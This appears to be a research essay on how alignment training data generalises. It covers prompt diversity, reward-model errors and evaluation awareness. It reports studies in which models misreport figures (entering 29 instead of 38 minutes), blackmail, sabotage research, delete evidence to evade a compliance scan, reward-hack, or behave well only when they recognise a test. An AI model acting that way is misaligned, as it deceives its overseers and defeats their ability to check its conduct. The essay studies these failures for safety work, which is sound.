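Training on a simple game thus carried over to quite different situations, most clearly in the largest model. The Llama difference was well within the margin of error. When the added instructions told the model to play a named fictional character, training lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 0.265 to 0.125 but did not protect the 9-billion-parameter model. After training, however, the larger model's accuracy on a separate ethics test fell from 78% to 66.5%. Two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend.

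Models of the same size can differ just as much. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models 248 scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged what a person should do, and in the other it took that person's place and had to act. OLMo 3 7B took an action it had judged wrong in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed screening. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap between judgement and action, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained Llama weights, showed no detectable gap. Even at a fixed size, then, whether judgement carries over to action depends on the training after pretraining.

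### What the response teaches

The ball model considers only prompts, but training uses prompts together with responses. Suppose a developer takes one small training step on prompt x with response y. The loss on another prompt x′ with desired response y′ changes by approximately

ΔL(x′, y′) ≈ −η · ∇L(x, y) · ∇L(x′, y′),

where η is the size of the step and the gradient ∇L is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest. Training on the first example helps with the second if their gradients point in similar directions. If one response to a prompt refuses and another complies, the two gradients may point in nearly opposite directions, even though the distance between the prompts is zero.

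This would explain why Anthropic's honeypot prompts, which closely resembled the tests, helped little until the responses contained ethical reasoning. Earlier training also matters, because the gradients depend on the model's current parameters. In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, models first trained on different documents learned different values from the same conversations.

In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, OLMo 3 and Llama made choices closer to their own judgements when asked to reason about the stakes first. But when following a written rule would harm someone who was absent, reasoning still moved OLMo 3 towards following it. Training on better-reasoned responses may therefore extend a model's respect for rules to new prompts more reliably than its concern for the people those rules are meant to protect.

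Refusal training may also change a narrower part of the model than training on moral reasoning does. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo 3's internal activations from one request to another. Copying more of the activity associated with morality changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals soon levelled off at the effect of a single signal for harm. If refusals depend mostly on that signal, more refusal training might make the signal sensitive to particular requests without drawing on what the model knows about ethics.

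However, refusals in Llama 3.1 8B responded to broader moral content. This explanation implies that refusal training should reach farther in Llama than in other models, but Llama had the largest gap between refusal rates on near and far prompts in Wang and colleagues' main results.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 11 kinds of refusal, models used a shared core of internal features plus others specific to each kind. Training that strengthened both would give some protection everywhere and more on prompts similar to the trained ones, which is roughly what happened with Mistral.

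### Is embedding distance the right distance?

Two prompts with similar embeddings can have very different effects on training. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of training examples and found little correlation between the similarity of their embeddings and the similarity of their gradients. Their data covered subjects such as mathematics, code and finance, so the correlation might be stronger for harmful requests. Still, the result suggests that advice about a power grid and an agent's decision about blackmail could have similar effects on training, despite having little text in common.

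A model can judge correctly what someone else should do and still act differently in that person's role. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average waiting time is below 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. OLMo 3 judged that the employee, Dana, should report the true figure. When the prompt put the model in Dana's role, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. The two prompts contained the same facts in the same order, and differed mainly in their pronouns and the model's task.

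Even changing the AI's name in a prompt can affect how a model behaves. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then drew less on its safety training and more on stories about AI from pretraining. A general-purpose embedding would probably place prompts that differ only in this name very close together, so a developer who filtered out near-duplicates might discard one of them.

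A better measure of distance may be possible. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests how well a probe trained to detect truth in one kind of statement works on another kind. In simulations, cosine similarity between probes explained between 1% and 55% of the variation in performance on new data. A version that accounts for how much the data vary in each direction explained at least 96%. The same correction may not work for trained behaviour, but the result shows that a poor measure of distance can make related cases look unrelated.

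## Whether to vary topics, formats or responses

Suppose a training set includes a request for help getting into an ex-partner's email account, and the developer has money for more data. The developer could add a request on a new topic, such as forging a prescription, or repeat the original request in a new format, with a long system prompt, some tools and several earlier turns. The developer could also collect more responses to the original prompt, so that there are more to compare during training, or pay for a better response.

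Researchers have mostly compared these options two at a time, and the early results seem to conflict.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024), Song, Yu and colleagues fixed the total number of responses and varied the number of prompts. They used a public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which has two responses to each prompt, and added as many as two more per prompt from older models. With 48,000 responses in total, they could train on 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. A reward model then scored the trained models' answers to held-out prompts.

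| Model and training method | 24,000 × 2 | 16,000 × 3 | 12,000 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, full ranking | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT 1.3B, best response only | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA 7B, full ranking | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA 7B, best response only | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Fewer prompts with more responses per prompt did better in every row. Extra prompts still helped, especially when there were few to begin with. With two responses per prompt and full rankings, doubling the prompts from 1,500 to 3,000 raised the OPT model's score by 2.5 points, while doubling them from 12,000 to 24,000 raised it by 1.0.

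Part of the advantage of extra responses comes from quality. In the "best response only" rows, the model never trains on the lower-ranked responses, so any gain must come from the best of four responses tending to be better than the best of two. The effort involved is also not quite equal, because a reward model ranked the responses and no person had to read the added ones. The held-out prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the test was unlikely to show much benefit from a wider range of prompts.

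Song and colleagues suspected that a simple count was a poor measure of variety in prompts. They proposed

d = r · mᵖ,

where m is the number of prompts and r is the share of two-token sequences left after removing repeats. They set the exponent p to 0.5, so if r stayed the same, four times as many prompts would double the diversity. Reward rose roughly in a straight line with d. For training on full rankings, the line's mean squared error was 77% lower than that of a line fitted to the number of prompts.

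This is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the datasets behind the fit were samples of different sizes from one collection. The fit may show little more than diminishing returns to size. In a better test, Song and colleagues kept the total at 12,000 prompts but chose half of them for low overlap with the others. This raised d from 18.86 to 19.75, and the reward rose by about 0.25 points on average over six comparisons, though it fell in one. Yang and colleagues later compared datasets of equal size and found that measures based on vocabulary were useless.

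### Why reward models gain more from prompts

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, varying the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For example, a set of 55,000 solutions could contain 5 for every question or 40 for an eighth of the questions. Among sets of equal size, those with more questions consistently produced better reward models, which more often picked a correct answer from several written by another model.

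When Hou and colleagues trained the answering model with reinforcement learning, more responses per prompt helped, but mostly between one and four. The average score on five benchmarks was 50.7% before this training, 52.3% with four responses per prompt and 53.0% with sixteen. A larger reward model with four responses gave 53.5%, so it helped more than twelve extra responses did. Adding prompts also had a limited effect. In runs that drew on more than 200,000 prompts, benchmark scores rose quickly and then almost levelled off.

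The two studies are compatible. A reward model has to judge answers to questions it hasn't seen, and forty solutions to one question probably repeat many of the same mistakes. A model that can already write a good answer needs to learn which of its possible answers to prefer, and a few comparisons on the same prompt help it learn this. The studies also covered different ranges, since Song and colleagues went from two responses to four, while the reward-model experiment started at five solutions per question. Hou and colleagues also saw large gains between two and four responses when training the answering model.

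### When extra responses are worth the cost

Newer work gives a more exact account of the trade-off. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on the gap between a model's average score on sampled prompts and its true average. With n prompts and K responses to each, the part of the bound due to sampling is proportional to

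1/√n + 1/√(nK).

Extra responses shrink only the second term. With 10,000 responses in total, one response to each of 10,000 prompts gives 0.02, and four responses to each of 2,500 prompts give 0.03. If every response costs the same and prompts are free, one response per prompt is therefore best.

Prompts do cost something, though. If c₁ is the cost of processing a prompt and c₂ is the cost of each response, the bound is lowest at

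K = (c₁/c₂)^(2/3),

or at one response if this comes to less than one. A developer who also has to create the prompts can include that in c₁. A prompt that costs eight times as much as a response then justifies four responses, and an elaborate agent scenario that costs 27 times as much justifies nine.

The bound only covers how accurately a sample measures the score, but reinforcement learning also usually needs both good and bad responses to the same prompt. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, eight responses have a 15% chance of including a failure and 64 responses have a 73% chance. Even so, splitting 64 responses evenly across eight such prompts would reveal a failure on an average of 1.2 prompts, so spreading responses over more prompts is still better here if the prompts are easy to obtain.

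The results differ when the set of prompts is fixed. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Additional computation could go towards more responses per problem, more problems per batch, or more training steps. The best number of responses per problem rose with the compute budget, reaching 512 on fairly easy problems and levelling off earlier on hard ones. On the easy set, varying the number of problems per batch changed performance by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of responses per problem.

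The number of distinct problems in the whole collection still matters, even when each batch contains only a few. When Cheng and colleagues cut the collection from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of responses stopped rising at 256 and using 512 led to overfitting, so extra responses could not fully make up for the missing problems.

The effect of extra responses also depends on difficulty. On the easy problems, they mainly increased the share that the model solved in all four attempts. On the hard problems, they increased the share it solved at least once. The first effect is probably closer to what a developer wants from safety training on familiar requests, where the model usually behaves well but occasionally lapses. These results may not carry over to safety training, though, because a program can check answers in mathematics but can't settle most questions of conduct.

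*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 5 and 64 responses per prompt on school mathematics problems. Both settings reached similar peak performance. Using five responses was more efficient per unit of computation, while using 64 was more efficient per training example. Developers who can easily generate new prompts therefore have less reason to collect many responses to each, provided the new prompts differ in substance from existing ones.

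### New topics or new formats

Adding prompts on a topic doesn't always improve a model's performance on that topic. For its preference training data, *Olmo 3* (2025) started with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 examples, which was already a strong baseline. Adding more code prompts lowered the model's scores on code benchmarks. The developers chose the mix of topics and the total size by experiment.

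Formats have received less attention, although they may explain some of the worst gaps in safety training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by changing the format of existing prompts for reinforcement learning. They left each harmful request or jailbreak attempt unchanged, added tool definitions, and replaced the short or missing system prompts with longer, more varied ones. Some of these described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present, so the prompts still had little in common with the honeypot tests.

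Mixing these prompts with the original chats made the model improve faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call this effect "small but significant" in their results, although their introduction says that the training substantially reduced misalignment. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together. A system prompt that argues for helping makes a request harder to refuse, so the benefit may not come from the tools.

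They attribute the original gap to training on chat data, which had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat. They suggest that in situations this data didn't cover, the model treated a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction about AI often does. They also warn that developers are rapidly adding new kinds of environments to teach capabilities, so safety data that once generalised well enough may stop doing so.

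Other studies support the general point that safety in chat doesn't guarantee safety with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without tools on identical prompts and policies, and reports that models that followed the policies in text violated them when given tools. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), four safety-trained models became much safer on legitimate but risky agent tasks after further safety training on such tasks, and kept 84% of that gain through later training for helpfulness.

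It also matters whether the threats in training prompts appear only in user messages or also in tool outputs. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training agents on threats from users made them better at resisting malicious text returned by tools, but not reliably. Agents trained on both kinds of threat did best.

New formats take fairly little work to add because the request, and often the standard for a good response, can stay the same. The main danger is accidentally linking a format to harmful requests. For example, if tools appear only alongside harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse whenever it has tools, so harmless requests need the same range of formats as harmful ones.

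Changing the system prompt can also make an existing response more instructive. In their honeypot experiments, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" to the system prompts of well-behaved responses. The instruction alone makes the model misbehave more, but training on good responses with it in the prompt reduced misalignment more than training on them without it, presumably because the model learned to behave well despite the instruction.

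The format can affect what a model learns from the same information. Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about Claude's constitution into chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. One possible reason is that the chats partly taught the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the constitution. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

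### Better prompts or better responses

The pipeline that produced Anthropic's advice data rewrote the prompts in one step and the responses in another. Kutasov and colleagues removed each step in turn and measured misalignment on the honeypots.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Advice data, full pipeline | about 1% |
| Advice data, prompts not rewritten | 2% |
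| Advice data, responses not rewritten | 19% |

The difference between 1% and 2% was within the margin of error. The advice data was nearly useless without rewritten responses, even though the generating model had already been prompted to write responses in line with the constitution. A developer with this pipeline who could run only one more pass with a capable model should use it to rewrite the responses.

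The result is much weaker evidence about whether to spend money on a wide range of prompts. The rewriting step only polished existing prompts, and no experiment removed the earlier steps that made them varied. A dataset with excellent responses to a hundred nearly identical dilemmas might have done badly. More realistic prompts may also have benefits that honeypot scores don't measure.

The ablation also complicates the case for distant prompts. The advice data needed rewritten responses, while the synthetic honeypots worked well without them. Perhaps a response has to explain a principle especially well for the model to apply it in a very different situation. But the instructions and the amounts of data also differed, so this is only a guess.

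Careful selection can matter more than volume in preference training too. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts with high preference variance, meaning that the preferences between their possible responses vary a lot. Training on the top 10% of prompts gave a better final model than training on the full set. The full-set run reached its best result only after about 64% of the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set barely improved a reward model, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 carefully checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

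The checking was affordable but slow. Human annotation cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months. They labelled only a couple of percent of the final data, and models extended these judgements to the rest.

### Edge cases and irrelevant details

Seth Herd's *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) argues for two kinds of variation in prompts, and compares alignment to teaching a neural network to recognise forks. If the training images show forks with three to five tines, the network may well get a fork with two or six wrong. The developer should include such edge cases and decide in advance what the right answer is. The training images should also show forks with different surface patterns, so that the network learns to ignore the patterns.

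For a language model, the edge cases are decisions that chat data rarely contains. In one of Herd's examples, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its weights out of the developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises it could influence people so that the world runs in ways nearly everyone would prefer. The irrelevant details include the setting, the length of the prompt and how much the model reasons before it answers. Herd expects a small proportion of such prompts to have little downside, but found no direct test on alignment.

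The reinforcement learning experiment with unused tools comes close to such a test, at least for irrelevant details. An unused tool shouldn't affect whether a model helps with a harmful request. The modest improvement is what we would expect if Herd's argument is right, although some of the new system prompts also changed how justified the request seemed.

The strongest reply in the comments is that Anthropic had already tried training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on high-stakes decisions, and the model became better at recognising tests. If so, good results on similar scenarios might not carry over to real ones, and finding a trustworthy held-out test would be the hardest part of the problem. Herd accepted that the attempt seemed to have backfired and suggested that the examples were too few and too similar in form. More varied contexts might help, but Herd was unsure how much. The cause is also uncertain,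 since Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar level of test recognition under a different training procedure, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

Another commenter asked how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions of a prompt, or cover more of them without spreading the examples too thinly. Herd conceded that nobody really knows. For example, a model might represent honesty when someone can check and honesty when it matters as two separate things, and training could strengthen only one of them.

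To help decide what to vary, developers can change one feature of a prompt at a time, such as the AI's name or the presence of an unused tool, and see whether the model's behavior changes. If a feature affects the model's behavior but shouldn't, it is a good candidate for more variation in training.

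## When errors in responses and scores cancel the gain from wider coverage

The model that writes the responses and the model that scores them are both likely to make more mistakes on prompts unlike those they learned from. Widening coverage to include unusual prompts can therefore teach the model being trained to behave badly in new situations, which may be worse than leaving those prompts out.

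Random mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose a scorer picks the better of two responses 95% of the time on ordinary chats and 60% of the time on unusual agent tasks. If its mistakes are random, comparisons from the agent tasks still help, but a developer needs about 100 times as many as from ordinary chats to be equally sure which kind of response is better. If the scorer consistently favours agents that exceed their instructions, extra comparisons only teach the model to do the same.

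### How scorers do on unfamiliar material

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward model that was right 72.3% of the time on familiar prompts and responses. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered its accuracy to 70.3%, and replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. Translation is a mild test because it doesn't change the meaning of a request.

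*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on new human-written prompts. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark was also meant to be harder, so unfamiliar prompts probably explain only part of the drop.

The problem seems worse for agents. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) stress-tested models used as judges and found that good performance on written answers did not carry over to agentic tasks. Changes in formatting reduced the judges' reliability more than changes in meaning did. Prompts in new formats tend to draw responses in new formats, so a developer who varies formats to improve coverage may get less reliable scores. Paying for a larger judge may not help, because in preliminary experiments some smaller open models were as reliable as the most expensive ones.

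### Information minus error

In *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) work out when synthetic data is worth adding despite its errors. Their theory covers a linear model fitted to trusted and synthetic examples together. The model predicts a label from a weighted sum of features. The value V of a synthetic set is how much adding it to the trusted data lowers the expected squared error on the target distribution.

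Under some simplifying assumptions, this value is a sum over directions, which are combinations of features:

V = Σᵢ wᵢ · [σ² · μᵢ/(1 + μᵢ) − τ² · μᵢ/(1 + μᵢ)² − ηᵢ² · (μᵢ/(1 + μᵢ))²].

Here wᵢ is the relevance of direction i to the target, and μᵢ is the ratio of synthetic to trusted information. Trusted labels have random noise σ², and synthetic labels have extra noise τ² and systematic error ηᵢ. The three terms are the information gained, the harm from the extra noise and the harm from the systematic error.

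For a direction with relevance 1, trusted noise 1 and excess synthetic noise 0.25, one unit of synthetic data is worth 0.5 − 0.0625, or about 0.44, if there is no systematic error. If the squared systematic error is 2, the last term subtracts another 0.5 and the value falls to about −0.06.

| Synthetic data, relative to trusted data | No systematic error | Squared error 0.5 | Squared error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
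| 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | −0.76 |

When the systematic error is large enough, the best amount is

μ* = (σ² − τ²)/(2η² − σ² − τ²).

When the squared systematic error is 2, the best dataset size is 0.75/2.75, or about 0.27 units, with a value of 0.08. A dataset larger than 0.75 units does more harm than good. When the squared error is 0.5, more data always helps, although the value never exceeds 0.5. As the dataset grows, random noise does less harm and systematic error does more.

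The formula measures systematic error against the precision of the trusted data. If the developer had only a quarter as much trusted data in this direction, the same mistake would count as a squared error of 0.5 instead of 2, and adding synthetic data would help. This supports covering rare situations, where trusted data is scarce, even with imperfect responses, although the mistakes are probably larger there too.

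### Where no trusted data exists

Without trusted data in a direction, a developer can't measure the error there, as Ba and colleagues prove in their Proposition 6. Suppose the synthetic labels give one kind of conduct a value of 3. The true value could be 3 with no error, or 1 with an error of 2, and the data would be the same in both cases. Trusted labels that cover the direction would help, but more synthetic labels from the same source would not.

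A developer who has just added a stratum, such as negotiations between agents, is usually in this position. A person has to check at least a few responses in the new stratum, no matter how good the scorer is on other strata.

### Tests on labels and on mathematics

Ba and colleagues first tested the theory on real texts and images with labels of controlled quality. Coverage alone didn't separate helpful texts from harmful ones, but the full formula closely predicted the effect of adding each text. For the images, they used labels from models with different error rates. The best amount of data fell as the labels got worse, and an estimate from a small trusted set closely matched this amount. A rule based only on coverage always selected every image.

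Their method for language models, Training-Aware Target Coverage, also needs a small trusted set. It estimates how much a training step on each synthetic example would lower the model's loss on that set, which accounts for the response as well as the prompt. It then builds the training set one example at a time. Each time, it shortlists the examples with the best estimated effects and adds the one that best covers directions the data still lacks.

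They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pool held 4,096 synthetic solutions, of which 65% were verified as correct, and the trusted set held 512 problems. After training on 128 selected solutions, the model answered 87.34% of the test problems correctly. Selecting for coverage alone gave 85.19%, and the best competing method, which uses estimated training effects, gave 86.07%. With 512 selected solutions, the lead over coverage alone grew to 2.99 points, but the lead over the competing method disappeared.

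The improvement over coverage alone is modest, about 22 of the 1,024 test problems in the first comparison. The experiment also concerns mathematics, and a trusted set would be harder to obtain for values. Ba and colleagues state that their experiments do not show that the method is suitable for safety-critical uses.

### A preference model that didn't know what to prefer

In Anthropic's honeypot experiments on alignment training, Kutasov and colleagues used a judge model to remove transcripts in which the assistant took the bait. Training on the remaining transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the score of the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic uses for RLHF, worked even less well.

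The prompts closely resembled the tests, so a lack of coverage can't explain the poor result. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model of the time, like Claude, was badly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in this setting. The preference model's training, like Claude's harmlessness training, may have lacked prompts with tools. If so, the preference model was least reliable on the prompts that Anthropic needed to add.

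The judge's task was easier, because it only had to recognise whether the assistant had done what the prompt tempted it to do. For unfamiliar prompts, a narrow question like this may work better than a general score, although it can't separate an excellent response from one that barely passes. Both filters can only choose among existing responses. Rewriting those responses can produce better ones, and it accounted for most of the benefit of Anthropic's advice data.

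### Choosing which comparisons to score

If reliable scores are scarce, a developer has to decide which comparisons to spend them on. Statisticians study this problem as optimal experimental design, and Liu and colleagues set out the standard version for reward models. Represent each response, together with its prompt, by a vector of features, and let Δ be the difference between the vectors for the two responses in a comparison. The information matrix of a set of comparisons is

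M = Σ p(1 − p) · ΔΔᵀ,

where p is the probability that the scorer prefers the first response. A comparison adds most information when the responses have very different features and either could win. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the responses are equally likely to win, but only about 0.05 when one of them wins 95% of the time.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which makes the range of plausible reward models as small as possible. Suppose there are two features and each comparison adds one unit of information about one of them. Splitting ten comparisons 5/5 gives a determinant of 5 × 5 = 25, while a 9/1 split gives only 9. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem that a D-optimal design also minimises the largest uncertainty about any available comparison. In the example, the larger variance is 1/5 with the 5/5 split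 and 1 with the 9/1 split.

The calculation assumes that scores are correct apart from random noise. A D-optimal design tends to pick comparisons with unusual features, and a scorer may be consistently wrong on those. The design also relies on an approximation around the current reward model. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

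In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object that D-optimality uses labels on questions that the reward model can already answer. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair of responses and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the better response is already clear. Their method scores each pair by the uncertainty minus the size of the estimated difference, which gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. It therefore selects the second pair for labeling.

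They prove that this can save many labels. In a simple case with d unrelated comparisons, one of them nearly tied with a reward difference of ε, a method based only on uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a difference of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their reward models were more accurate than those from five other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly. However, a slightly biased scorer may pick the wrong response most often on near-ties.

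Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, connect the choice of comparisons to the trained model instead of the reward model. They prove that after DPO on n comparisons, the model's shortfall from the best achievable result is at most of order

tr(I · M⁻¹)/n,

where M is now the average information from one comparison and I measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on each direction. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from those comparisons can do better by more than a constant factor.

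In the two-feature example, suppose behaviour depends nine times as strongly on the first feature as on the second. D-optimality still gives five comparisons to each, so the shortfall is proportional to 9/5 + 1/5 = 2. Giving seven to the first and three to the second lowers that sum to 9/7 + 1/3, or about 1.62.

Han and colleagues also used their criterion to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts about film reviews. A small model trained on the resulting comparisons achieved higher rewards than a model trained on the first 175, for the same departure from its starting point. A model trained on selected pairs from Anthropic's comparisons also won more often against reference answers. The baselines in both experiments were arbitrary subsets, which are fairly easy to beat. The theory assumes that labels reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover a scorer that consistently prefers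 the wrong conduct.

### A better reward model or a better-behaved model

Zhao and Jun acknowledge that it is still unclear how a reward model's performance affects the model trained with it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured the performance of both kinds of model. They had 30 models answer the same prompts, used various rules to choose two responses to each prompt, and had a judge model decide which was better. They used the dataset from each rule to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the starting model.

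| Responses compared | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two that are both likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Always the same small and large model | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Always comparing the same two models gave the best fine-tuned model and the worst reward model. Choosing the most uncertain pairs did no better than choosing at random for reward models, allowing for noise, and did worse for fine-tuned models. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning benefits from clear contrasts, while reward models need variety. The tests covered mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat, so the ranking might differ for how models behave in difficult situations.

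Clear contrasts have another advantage on unusual prompts, because a small scoring error is less likely to reverse a large difference in quality. They don't help when the scorer's standard for good conduct is wrong, since the scorer may then rank a bad response first with high confidence.

Selection can also fail to help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts on which a model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses that the model itself ranks furthest apart. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, the method had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. The main exception was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose general ability sometimes collapsed after training on random pairs but held steady with selection. The study covered only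 one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

The quality of the judge mattered more in some of their runs. Models trained against a weak judge often won more than 90% of comparisons by that judge's verdict while losing over ten points on standard tests of ability. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have thought training was going very well.

A reward model that does well on benchmarks may still be a bad scorer. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. One of the trained models kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the other's average score collapsed.

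This can happen because, as the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, training shifts the model towards responses that the scorer overrates. Such responses may have been rare or absent in the data used to check the scorer. This is the same reward hacking that Pre-PPO is designed to limit. Unusual prompts probably make reward hacking easier, because they lead to more kinds of response that nobody has checked.

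Some scoring errors harm training much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, counts every wrong ranking equally, though some are harmless and a few help. Measures that weight errors by their expected harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

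Accuracy is a better guide in some settings. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained agents to do phone tasks, using rewards from different judges. Agents trained with a rule-based checker did best, followed by those whose judge was GPT-5-mini, which was more accurate here than the larger GPT-5.2. A program can often check the results of phone tasks, as it can with mathematics problems.

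## Whether test-like prompts teach models to recognise tests

Even with good prompts and accurate scores, a developer must check whether the trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Training on honeypots makes a good score on similar tests less informative. It may also teach the model to behave well only when a scene looks staged.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. If honeypot training raises recognition to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%. In real use, where the model suspects a test 1% of the time, the failure rate is 9.9% both before and after the training.

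### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing, with each model. The cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, allow a rough comparison. Sonnet 4.5 trained on honeypots, whereas Opus 4.5 trained on requests from users whose problems had a convenient but unethical solution.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, the model called out or refused a scenario as a suspected test or trick in about 13% of automated audits, in which another model invents the scenario and plays the user and the tools. On a set of 100 synthetic honeypots, it mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model made such remarks in 16.6% of the institute's own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

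However, when the institute asked the models directly whether a scene was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. Training may therefore have changed how often the model mentions tests more than how well it recognises them. Anthropic saw similar remarks during training, largely in environments about how agents behave when the stakes are high. It suspects the remarks are linked to its harmlessness training, which had expanded to cover behaviours like those in the tests.

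To see whether awareness of being tested affected the model's conduct, Anthropic looked for directions in its internal activations that represent ideas such as a fictional scene or a test, and suppressed each one while the model ran. In one honeypot, the model learned that a compliance scan would expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. It normally refused to do so, but with one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and deleted the files. The normal response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness can also affect conduct.

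Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that the model raised the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of about 1,800 audits. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had similar awareness scores when Anthropic ran both through the same audits, although Sonnet 4.5's reported rate was higher, at 13%. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training. Leaving out honeypots was evidently not enough to prevent awareness.

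Anthropic partly attributes this to having trained Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' prompts, since testing is one possible motive. If so, the prompts that replaced the honeypots may also have taught the model to suspect that it was being tested.

The clearer difference is in what happened when Anthropic suppressed the signs of awareness.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour under suppression | Opus 4.5, misbehaviour under suppression |
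|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic honeypots | Rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | – |
| Sabotaging research | Rose from 0% to a few percent | No change |
| Framing someone for a crime | Stayed at 0% | No change |
| Blackmail | – | Rose slightly |
| Automated audits | Rose, in some cases well beyond the effect of random directions | Rose modestly, with similar but weaker effects from random directions |

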